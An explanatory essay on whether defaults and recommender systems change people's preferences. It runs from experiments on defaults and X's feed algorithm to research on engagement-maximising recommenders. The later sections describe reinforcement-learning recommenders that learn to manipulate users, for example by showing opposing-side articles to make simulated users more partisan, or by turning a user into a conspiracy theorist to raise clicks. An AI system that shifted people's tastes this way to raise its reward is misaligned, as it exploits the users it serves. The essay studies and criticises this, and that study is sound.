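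The Bing experiment is the best candidate for a lasting change in taste. Many people who kept Bing had corrected a mistaken belief about its quality, and many in the changed-default group had not bothered to switch back. But more than half of those who actively chose to keep it said they had got used to it, and reversing its search results drove few of them away. Some may have come to like Bing itself, while others may just have learned how to use it.

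## Do the effects last after the default is removed?

People in the Bing experiment could keep using their new default by doing nothing. A default can less easily affect choices after a shop removes it, because shoppers no longer have a preselected option to accept. It could still affect a shopper's later choices if her earlier choice had changed what she thinks she likes.

Self-perception theory explains how a default's effects might last after it is removed. According to the theory, people with vague preferences work them out from their own behaviour, as they would work out a stranger's. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who sees a shampoo she remembers buying before. She has forgotten that she was in a rush or that the shampoo was on special offer, so she assumes she had a good reason and buys it again. She could make the same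 mistake about a shampoo that a shop had once preselected for her.

Cognitive dissonance theory makes a similar prediction for a different reason. Choosing between two good options is uncomfortable because it means giving up the attractions of one and accepting the faults of the other. People ease this discomfort by coming to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

### A statistical artefact in the early experiments

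The psychologist Jack Brehm seemed to confirm this in 1956. He had people rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall, which psychologists call "spreading". Other researchers repeated the experiment for half a century and usually found the same thing.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that spreading would occur even if nobody's preferences changed. The usual measure is

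$$\text{spreading}=(r_2-r_1)_{\text{chosen}}-(r_2-r_1)_{\text{rejected}}$$

where *r*₁ is an item's first rating and *r*₂ its second. Suppose a woman's true liking for two kettles is 7.4 and 6.6 out of ten, but ratings are imprecise and she happens to give both a 7. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 7.4 and 6.6. If she always chooses the kettle she truly prefers, the spreading will average 0.8. If she chooses it only three times in four, it will average 0.4 (0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8). Her choice has revealed a preference that the first ratings missed, and the researcher mistakes this for a change.

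Chen and Risen tested the argument by having people evaluate the items twice before choosing between them. They still found spreading, which the choice could not have caused because it had not yet happened. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated ten people with fixed preferences choosing among 80 items, and ran the simulation 10,000 times. It produced clear spreading after difficult choices and almost none after easy ones, a pattern psychologists had taken as a sign of cognitive dissonance.

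In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated and holds only in a narrower case. But the simulation does not rely on the proof, so we still cannot tell from the older experiments whether choosing changes preferences.

### Better tests of whether choosing changes preferences

Researchers can avoid the artefact by making sure a choice reveals nothing about the person. In some experiments, a computer picked an item at random and researchers led people to believe they had chosen it themselves. People still tended to rate the "chosen" item higher afterwards. Alós-Ferrer and Granic quote a small average effect (*d* = 0.26) from Izuma and Murayama's review. *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* also addresses Chen and Risen's criticism and reaches the conclusion in its title.

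In most of these experiments, people rated things like faces or holiday destinations, with nothing at stake. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether the effect persists when people choose for real money. They recruited 840 people in Britain, had each make 16 choices between lotteries, and paid each person according to one of those choices, picked at random.

One lottery, for example, paid £4.20 with a probability of 40 percent and £1.40 otherwise. In the first stage, the researchers randomly assigned people to compare it with either a slightly worse lottery, perhaps one with a top prize of £4.00, or a slightly better one. The first group chose the original and the second rejected it, so the random assignment determined who chose it, without deceiving anyone. In the second stage, everyone compared the original with a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse.

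In the second stage, people who had chosen the original lotteries in the first stage picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had rejected them and 6.06 for a separate group who had never seen them before. These figures leave out anyone who took an obviously worse lottery in the first stage, but including those people made no real difference. The researchers had planned for a sample of 650 but ended up with 586, so they could have missed a very small effect.

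This is good evidence that choosing something does not automatically make people want it more. It is weaker evidence against self-perception theory, which is about people who are unsure what they like. Someone who takes a £4.20 prize over a £4.00 one learns nothing about her tastes, and she can see all of the second lottery's prizes and odds on the screen. People can be less sure what they like when they choose a kettle or a sofa. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also leave open whether a choice that involves a real trade-off can change preferences.

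### Passive acceptance and later choices

If people learn their tastes from their choices, they should learn less from a choice they barely thought about. In *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues tested this idea in three experiments and a field study. They expected accepting a default to influence a person's next choice less than actively choosing the same option.

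In one experiment, 1,589 Americans chose a hotel and a rental car for an imagined trip to Toronto. The luxury hotel cost only $5 a night more than the standard one, so over 90 percent took it whether or not it was preselected. Of the people who chose their hotel first and without a default, 45 percent then chose the luxury car. When the luxury hotel had been preselected, only 33 percent did, about the same as the 32 percent among people who chose the car first. Choosing a luxury hotel seemed to make people more likely to choose a luxury car, but only when the hotel had not been preselected.

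In another experiment, 2,391 people chose between a standard and a luxury hotel, first in Toronto and then in Montreal, where the luxury hotel cost $30 a night more. This seemed cheap to people who had just seen a $150 difference in Toronto, and 67 percent of them chose the luxury hotel in Montreal. After a $5 difference in Toronto, only 38 percent did. Preselecting the better-value hotel in Toronto roughly halved this gap in Montreal, from 29 to 16 percentage points.

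In the third, 1,566 people designed a sofa. Preselecting the more expensive frame did not lead more people to choose that frame, but it cut the share who then chose the more expensive fabric from 77 to 69 percent. The default made the average sofa $16 cheaper, although a shop might have set it to raise the price.

The default did not increase choices of the preselected option in any of these experiments. Donkers and colleagues intended this in the two travel experiments, where they wanted nearly everyone to choose the same option with or without a default. The results show that accepting a preselected option has a different influence from choosing it, but they cannot show what happens to people who choose a different option than they would have without the default.

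#### Defaults on a car maker's website

Some defaults in the field study did change choices. A premium car maker invited customers on its website to use a test version of its car configurator, which had one of four sets of defaults, assigned at random. The standard version had no defaults. Over 49 weeks, people designed 1,123 cars on the test version and 7,485 on the standard one. The cars cost about €58,000 on average.

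| Set of defaults | Spending on features with a default | Spending on other features | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most basic | +€260 | −€286 | −€25 |
| Second | +€627 | +€394 | +€1,021 |
| Third | +€936 | −€679 | +€256 |
| Most luxurious | +€1,202 | −€640 | +€561 |

All the increases in the first column were statistically significant, but in the second column only the decreases for the two most luxurious sets were significant. Customers who accepted expensive wheels and seats seem to have spent less on other parts of the car. The comparison with the standard version is not fully reliable, because people who volunteered for a test version may have wanted different cars from other customers.

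To separate the effects of individual defaults, Donkers and colleagues fitted a model in which each choice changes how much the customer is drawn to expensive options. In simplified form,

$$\alpha_{\text{next}}=\alpha_{\text{now}}+\beta p$$

where *α* is her liking for expensive options and *p* is the price of the option she has just taken, on a scale from −1 for the cheapest to 1 for the dearest. When there was no default, *β* was 0.083, so choosing an expensive option made her slightly more likely to choose another. After she accepted a default it was −0.224, and after she rejected one it was close to zero.

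If people only learned less about themselves by passively accepting a default, *β* would fall towards zero but not below it. Donkers and colleagues think it became negative because customers also had a budget, and the website displayed a running total. An expensive default uses up the budget even if the customer barely thinks about it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by hiding the total.

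### The same choice a day later

All of these later choices were about something new and were made in the same session. In *The Effects of Nudges*, Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse (2021) asked people to make the same kind of choice on two consecutive days, with a default only on the first day.

In two of their three experiments, people could answer either a 7-minute questionnaire or a 12-minute one, which was the default. The longer one would help the researchers but paid nothing extra. In the third experiment, people made ten hypothetical choices in an online supermarket, where the researchers preselected and enlarged one of two healthier products.

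| What people chose | Number of people | Day 1, with the default | Day 1, without it | Day 2, after the default | Day 2, never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer questionnaire, first experiment | 1,077 | 57.2% | 50.9% | 51.4% | 45.6% |
| Longer questionnaire, second experiment | 1,036 | 64.3% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 53.2% |
| The preselected healthier food | 969 | 29.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% | 23.5% |

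The effect of the questionnaire default was about as large on the second day as on the first. In the first experiment, the difference on day 2 narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and the researchers had almost tripled the sample after seeing a smaller effect on day 1 than they had expected. The second experiment is more convincing because the sample was planned and the difference was clear (*p* = 0.003). For food, the gap shrank from 6.7 points to 2.0, which chance could explain.

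Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues suggest that the default changed people's attitudes, as self-perception theory predicts. People who chose the longer questionnaire had a better opinion of long questionnaires (5.1 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale), and those who rated them higher were more likely to choose the longer one again. But the researchers measured these attitudes only after the choice, so some people may have felt that way all along. The groups with and without the default also had almost identical average attitudes. If the default had improved attitudes by leading more people to choose the longer version, the default group should have been slightly more favourable.

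People may also simply have wanted to be consistent. Someone who agreed to help the researchers on Monday may feel awkward about refusing the same request on Tuesday, even if she dislikes questionnaires. People are unlikely to feel this way about hypothetical grocery choices, which could explain why the food default had no clear effect a day later. The experiments also differed in the number of choices and in whether those choices had real consequences, so the different results may not be due to the subject matter.

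#### Two opposing effects

These results fit with those of Donkers and colleagues if a default has two opposite effects on later choices. It leads more people to take an option the first time, but each of them may learn less from having taken it. Suppose 40 percent of shoppers choose a quiet kettle without a default, and choosing it makes them 20 percentage points more likely to choose a quiet toaster. Those kettle choices add 8 points to the toaster's share (0.40 × 20). If a default raises the kettle's share to 60 percent but halves the carry-over to 10 points, the kettle choices add only 6 points (0.60 × 10), so the shop sells more quiet kettles but fewer quiet toasters than it would without the default.

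A default's effect is more likely to last when the shopper faces the same choice again, because she needs only to remember what she did last time. Van Rookhuijzen and colleagues note that in earlier experiments where a default changed the first choice, it had either no effect on later, different choices or a compensating one. They also describe a trial in which workers' desks were set to standing height by default for two weeks, and people were still standing more often two months later. The trial measured groups, so it is unclear whether the same individuals kept standing. Two weeks also gave people time to form a habit, unlike a single questionnaire.

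### Learning to follow defaults

A default can also influence later decisions by teaching people whether defaults are worth following. In *'Good Nudge Lullaby'* (de Haan and Linde, 2018), people repeated a task, some with good defaults and others with random ones. After 25 rounds, the good defaults became random too, according to *Default options can lead to poorer choices*, an account from the Norwegian School of Economics. By then, the people with good defaults were choosing them almost every time.

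They kept following defaults more than the others did, and performed worse as a result. *Nudge lullaby* (2011), an earlier version of the research, reports that this held even after controlling for a measure of effort, though the effect was statistically significant only for men. The difference between men and women may be due to chance and is not a good reason to expect women to be unaffected.

The lesson people learn depends on what they experience. Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024), in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, gave people 100 rounds of choosing between a recommended default and an alternative, and told them after each round what both options had paid. The default was slightly better on average in both versions of the task. In one version, it paid 0.1 points more every time. In the other, it worked like insurance. The alternative paid 1 point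 more than the default in 90 percent of rounds and 10 points less in the rest, an average loss of 0.1 points:

$$0.9\times 1-0.1\times 10=-0.1$$

In the first experiment, with 180 people, participants accepted the default 88 percent of the time when it was always better, but 36 percent of the time when it worked like insurance. In a second experiment, with 165 people and a preselected button, the rates were 89 and 33 percent. In both versions, most people accepted the default at first. In the insurance version of the second experiment, acceptance fell from about 90 percent to 38 percent by the third round.

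Roth and colleagues explain this by supposing that people rely on a few past experiences. If someone recalls five rounds, the chance that none of them included the rare loss is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. In that case, the default seems to have left her a point worse off every time. This simple model predicts an acceptance rate of about 41 percent, which is close to what the researchers observed.

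In both sets of experiments, people learned something about defaults, but nothing suggests that what they valued changed. The practical effect could still be large. If a shopping assistant has chosen good batteries and socks for months, its owner may accept whichever kettle it picks, including one that earns the shop a higher margin. Most kettles don't break, so if an assistant keeps recommending an extended warranty, she may learn to ignore its advice, even if the warranty is worth having.

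### Turning X's feed algorithm on and off

Most of the experiments so far lasted minutes or days and involved small decisions. People use social media for years, and the feed they see is a default. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between two feeds. The default was an algorithmic feed, which showed posts selected for each user, including some from accounts they did not follow. The chronological feed showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first.

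In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of these feeds for an average of seven weeks between July and September 2023. They recruited active users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation, and paid them $2.50 to stay on their assigned feed and return for a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who returned, about 85 percent said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

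Before the experiment, 76 percent of these people used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. Among chronological users, 580 switched to the algorithm and 626 stayed. Among algorithmic users, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed.

The table shows the effect of each switch, in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. For political attitudes, positive numbers mean a more conservative position or, on Ukraine, one closer to the Russian government's.

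| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of and engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| View that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current events combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

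Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on everything in the table except the last row. The effects were small but not trivial. For example, 25 percent of the people who switched to the algorithm considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 percentage points lower among those who switched.

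Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the outcomes. The study had enough people to detect one, since the group that started on the algorithm was three times as large as the other. If turning it off had undone the 0.12 shift in the combined measure, the estimate would have been about −0.12, far outside the margin of error around the actual estimate of 0.02.

#### Partisanship and polarisation

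Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too firmly held to change in a few weeks. Opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader can change more easily, because people are still learning about these subjects.

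Here too, a change in attitude may be a change in belief rather than in preference. Someone who reads more criticism of Zelensky may think less of him while still wanting the same things from a leader. If she changes her mind about which policies are most important, that looks more like a change in preference, but it could also come from a new belief about, say, how common crime is. The researchers also surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feeds, so the attitudes may partly reflect what people had read that week.

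#### The accounts people follow

Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts each person would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6 percent of the chronological feed, and posts from political activists made up 27.3 percent, compared with 21.5 percent. Posts from news organisations made up only 11.3 percent of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7 percent of the chronological feed. The share of liberal posts was only slightly higher in the algorithmic feed.

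The researchers think the effects last because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Some users who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Among them, 11.7 percent of people who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who had not. The increase was concentrated in the accounts of conservative activists. People who turned the algorithm off still followed much the same accounts as people who kept it.

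An account that someone follows still appears in their chronological feed after they turn off the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues measured this effect by checking what people would see in chronological order at the end of the experiment. People who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm would see 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched, a difference of 9 percentage points. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment.

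The mechanism makes sense, but the evidence for it comes from few people. Only 556 chronological users shared their account names, and the 3.7-point gap in following a conservative account amounts to about ten people. Even fewer ran the browser extension at the end. The experiment can also show only that the algorithm changed both attitudes and follows, not how much of the change in attitudes came from the new accounts.

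#### People who had chosen the chronological feed

All the evidence that the algorithm changes political views comes from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. They were unusual, since they had rejected X's default. On average, they were slightly older and more educated than users who began on the algorithmic feed, more of them were white, and they used X more often and more for news.

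Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on these characteristics, and the results held. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who like to control what they see may choose a chronological feed and may also react differently when they lose it. The effects appeared to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the group was too small to compare kinds of users reliably.

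Many of these people had probably seen the algorithmic feed before they turned it off, because it was the default, so the experiment may understate the effect of seeing it for the first time. It also covers one platform during one summer, about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, and X can change its algorithm at any time.

### What switching a feed off can measure

Before this experiment, the best-known evidence on feeds came from Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues recount that academics working with Meta, which owns both, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. Those people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

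The Meta experiment tested only what happens when people who already have a feed algorithm lose it, so it doesn't show that feed algorithms have no effect on political views. The same test on X also found no effect, even though turning the algorithm on did have one.

A simple model shows why the two tests can differ. Let *M* be the effect of having the algorithm now, and *L* the lasting effect of having had it at all, for instance through the accounts a person has followed. Then

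$$\text{turning on}=L+M\qquad\text{turning off}=-M$$

On X, turning the algorithm on changed the combined measure of attitudes by about 0.12, and turning it off changed the measure by about 0.02. That makes *M* about −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, and *L* about 0.14, so nearly all of the effect would be lasting. The Meta experiment could estimate only *M*, so its result is compatible with a large *L*, a small one or none.

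The model assumes that both groups of users respond to the algorithm in the same way, but we can't be sure they do on X. No one in the experiment turned the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. If researchers had moved the 580 people who switched to the algorithm back to their old chronological feed and followed them for another few months, they could have seen directly whether the change in attitudes lasted.

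We also can't infer from the X results what Facebook's algorithm did in 2020, because the two companies' algorithms may promote different things and X attracts people who are more interested in politics. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether offer another clue, since leaving removes both the algorithm and the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. Another, during the 2020 election, found a drop in support for Trump among people who deactivated Facebook, but the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

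A platform could measure the effect of first exposure by randomly assigning new users to different feeds before they have followed anyone, and later giving everyone the same feed. Similarly, a shop could preselect a kettle for a random group of new customers, later remove the default, and compare their subsequent purchases with those of customers who never had it. Removing the default from customers who have had it for years would measure only how much they still depend on it.

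## When does a recommender gain from changing its users' tastes?

A recommender can change people's tastes even if nobody at the company wants it to. Engineers train these systems to increase a reward, usually a measure of engagement such as clicks or viewing time. If people's tastes respond to what they see, the system can increase its later reward by changing those tastes.

Suppose a video app shows a user one video per round, about either comedy or chess. She clicks on comedy 60 percent of the time. At first she clicks on chess only 50 percent of the time, but each chess video raises that figure by 5 percentage points, up to a limit of 90 percent. The expected number of clicks from 20 rounds of chess is

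$$\sum_{n=0}^{19}\min(0.9,\;0.5+0.05n)=16.2$$

where *n* is the number of chess videos she has already seen.

| Number of rounds | Expected clicks from showing only comedy | Expected clicks from showing only chess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

A system that plans only one round ahead shows comedy every time. A system that plans over all 20 rounds shows chess, because the 0.15 clicks it loses in the first two rounds are few compared with the extra clicks it gains later. Its engineers told it only to maximise clicks, and cultivating a taste for chess is the best way to do that.

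Whether the recommender gains depends on how quickly tastes change. If each chess video raised the click rate by only 1 percentage point, 20 rounds of chess would bring 11.9 clicks, and comedy would still be the better choice.

Clicks alone cannot show whether the user acquired a new taste for chess or discovered that she already liked it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, models people who learn their own preferences from what they consume. They learn most accurately when they try one thing at a time. When they try several things together, they can attribute a pleasant surprise to the wrong one. For example, a listener who always hears a new singer between her favourite songs may overestimate how much she likes the singer. A system could therefore change what people believe about their tastes without changing the tastes themselves.

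### Feedback loops without planning

Systems that look only one round ahead can also shift tastes. Suppose such a system occasionally shows a user a chess video to gather data. After three of these, she clicks on chess 65 percent of the time, so the system switches to chess and her taste for it keeps growing.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse loops of this kind. They give the user a level of interest *μ* in each item, which can be positive or negative, and convert it into a probability of clicking, *φ*. In the self-reinforcing case, a click raises her interest by a small amount *δ*, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. The expected change each time she sees the item is

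$$\varphi\delta-(1-\varphi)\delta=\delta(2\varphi-1)$$

A user's interest in an item tends to shrink if she clicks on it less than half the time, and to grow if she clicks more than that, which makes her click even more. Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate when interest moves without limit from where it began, and they prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item.

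They also simulated five recommenders that each chose five items at a time from a pool of 100. Four of them soon narrowed both their recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. The fifth, which chose at random, also shifted her interests, but much more slowly. Her interests shifted fastest with the system that picked the items whose appeal changed most quickly, and second fastest with one that had perfect information about her current interests and showed her favourites. More accurate predictions can therefore speed up the loop.

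Adding new items to the pool stopped the drift for some recommenders. For the one that tried every new item first, slow growth of the pool was enough, while another needed the pool to grow faster. The two recommenders with perfect information kept returning to the same few items however fast the pool grew.

All of this depends on interest feeding on itself. In a simpler version of the model, interest changes according to

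$$\mu_{\text{next}}=(1+k)\mu_{\text{now}}+b$$

If *k* is positive, interest moves away from its balance point faster and faster. If *k* is between −2 and 0, perhaps because people get bored with things they have seen too often, interest settles at −*b*/*k*. We cannot tell from the mathematics which case describes real people. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot observe interests directly and would need a good substitute to test the model.

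### Incentives that training can uncover

A system can also raise its score by changing who its users are. If extreme users are easier to predict than moderate ones, a recommender that drives the moderates away will predict clicks more accurately. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system will learn to do this. The incentive exists whenever such a change would improve the score, but the system may not learn to act on it if training rewards only immediate results.

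The researchers used a repeated game to test whether short-sighted training keeps incentives hidden. Cooperating loses a learner half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round, so a learner trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate. Ordinary short-sighted learners passed. They often failed when the researchers added a second layer of training, which ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperative learners scored better over time, so the second layer tended to keep them.

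Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news service. The second layer improved prediction accuracy more quickly, but it also made users' interests change faster and by more. The simulation was built so that seeing an article always increased interest in its topic, so the experiment shows only that the second layer made these changes larger. Moving learners between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

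A company could create a second layer like this by accident. If it trains several recommenders to get the next click, but keeps whichever has the most engagement after three months, it is selecting for long-term effects that it didn't train for.

Other systems plan ahead by design. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time, and YouTube and Meta have worked on using it for recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that such systems can learn "user tampering", or manipulating people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. By their definition, a system tampers if it ever recommends something it would not have learned to recommend if its choices had no effect on later preferences. The system that shows only chess meets this definition, because it would have shown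 comedy without the growing taste for chess.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a system to recommend 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A simulated "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. The simulation assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on their own side's, a simplified version of an effect researchers have reported among social media users.

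The system learned a strategy with three stages. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. In the second half, it recommended articles from the user's own side. The strategy also worked on types of user that were not in its training. The system could not shift centrists' opinions in this way, so it recommended centrist articles to them.

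The manipulation earned little extra reward. A much simpler system, which chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept using the one with the most clicks, collected about as much. Engineers might therefore be able to avoid manipulation while losing little reward. But the trained system learned the manipulative strategy each time the researchers retrained it, so they could not rely on training to find the harmless alternative.

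### Checking a recommender before release

An operator would ideally find out how a new recommender affects tastes before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes a way to do this with records of what earlier systems showed and what people chose. Preferences do not appear in the records, so the method trains a model to infer them from choices:

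$$P(x\mid h,s)=\sum_u P(x\mid u,s)\,P(u\mid h)$$

Here *x* is the item a person chooses, *s* is the list she sees, *h* is her history and *u* stands for her possible preferences. The researchers have to specify the first term in the sum, which describes how preferences lead to choices. The model then learns to infer preferences from her history.

The operator can then test the new recommender on simulated users. The model predicts a user's choice from the first list, adds it to her history, updates its estimate of her preferences and repeats this for the next list. This forecasts how her preferences would change under a system she has never used.

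The operator needs a baseline to judge whether the change is a problem. The researchers use two "safe" ones. The first is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as suspect. The second is the preferences she would develop "naturally", ideally if she could see and absorb everything available. No one can collect data on that, so the researchers instead use the preferences she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random. This removes the effect of the system's selection, but a person without a recommender would not watch videos at random either.

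The method then changes the reward so that the system earns credit for each item the user chooses according to how much she values it under her current preferences, her initial ones and her "natural" ones. An item she values only under her changed preferences therefore earns less. The table shows simulation results, with higher scores meaning that she would value her choices more.

| System | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Total |
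|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, with the changed reward | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with the changed reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the changed reward, the system that planned ahead earned the most engagement by moving users to preferences that made them easier to predict. Judged by their original preferences, the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The changed reward mostly prevented this, but engagement fell by 30 percent, which would be a serious loss for a commercial platform.

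These figures come from a setting where the researchers knew the simulated users' true preferences. The researchers also trained systems using only the model's estimates. For the ordinary planning system, the model's estimate of the total was 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. For the system with the changed reward, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. An operator relying on these estimates would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated how far the first had shifted people's preferences.

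The method has not been tested on real users, and the simulation favoured the result. The researchers deliberately made some preferences more predictable than others, so that a system would gain by moving users towards the more predictable ones. They also made the simulated users tend to adopt whichever preferences were most convenient, given what the system was likely to show them. Real preferences may change for many other reasons, and the model would need much more varied data to capture them.

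### Which preferences should a system serve?

If a system can change what a person wants, its engineers have to decide which of her preferences count, and choosing a baseline is part of that decision. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of making it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences that the system serves | Main problem |
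|---|---|
| The ones she has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The ones she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The ones she started with | She may be unable to change her mind |
| The ones she would have developed without the system | The system cannot help her to improve on them |
| The ones she has at each moment, as long as they develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do very little |
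| The ones that affect only the next step | The system can still gain from short-term manipulation |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which set is correct |
| Every set she could come to have, all of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement can gain from changing their users' tastes, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one. Over three or more steps, the system scores highest by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

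Serving Bob's initial preferences would avoid this, but it can fail in other ways. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would make him miserable. An assistant that served his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him writing poetry even after he came to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues also examine how far ahead a system should plan. They prove, for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second, that over a long enough period a system always gains from influencing a person if doing so leads to a higher average reward. The same is true in the chess example, where a click rate of 90 percent instead of 60 percent eventually makes up for any early loss.

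Looking only one step ahead removes many of these incentives but can create others. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust in the platform later, and a short-sighted system ignores that loss. YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

Another option is to allow some influence but limit it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes capping how much a system may change someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. To enforce these caps, an operator would have to measure the changes, which nobody has yet managed with real users.

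People can also limit the influence themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) uses a related model and finds that a user can be better off overall if she holds back, even though she consumes less of what she enjoys. Both models assume that she notices the system's influence, which would be difficult if her tastes changed gradually.

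### Evidence from real users

The best recent evidence on feedback loops comes from a spring 2022 experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps. The app had 28 celebrities record friendly reminders that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, it slightly raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

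The reminders backfired. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the week of the campaign and was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later. The effect is surprisingly large, since the boost put a reminder in the feeds of only about one in six eligible users.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign changed the recommender more than it changed the users. The app had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked, which also left it with little data to correct the mistake. When these people responded well to a celebrity's reminder, the system updated its estimate of what they liked and changed their feeds.

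To test this explanation, the researchers separated what the app recommended from how people responded:

$$\text{videos watched}=\text{videos recommended}\times\text{share of those watched}$$

Over the following eight weeks, games took up a 3.9 percent larger share of recommendations than they would have otherwise, and books a 2.4 percent smaller share. The increases were generally largest in categories that the app already tended to show to fans of celebrity content. But the share of recommendations that people watched rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. If the reminders had given people a new taste for celebrity content, that share should have risen particularly in the categories the app associated with its fans.

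The effects on celebrity recommendations were also largest for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, about whom the system probably had the most to learn. The researchers cannot rule out that the reminders made people like the app more in general, but time spent on its live streams, which a separate system recommends, did not change significantly. Most likely, the recommender discovered tastes that people already had.

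Other recent work with real data does not settle whether recommenders change tastes. *MEMOIR* (2026) tracks how the categories and ratings in people's Amazon reviews change over time, but the data do not separate the effect of Amazon's recommendations from other causes, such as ageing, moving house or having children. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* uses a single snapshot of news readers' declared interests, so researchers cannot tell whether the readers ever revised them.

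*SimUSER* (2025) used language models to simulate 50 users and recommended them only action and horror films. The simulated users came to rate those genres more highly, especially after 20 pages of recommendations. The models may have reproduced this pattern from descriptions of human behaviour in their training data, so the result is weak evidence about how real viewers would respond.

### Have deployed recommenders done this?

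Researchers have not shown that any deployed recommender has learned to earn more engagement by changing what its users want. To show this, they would need evidence that people's preferences changed, that the change increased the system's reward, and that the system behaved differently because of it. The experiment on X found lasting changes in political attitudes and in the accounts people followed, but it did not test whether those changes increased engagement or whether the algorithm had learned to cause them.

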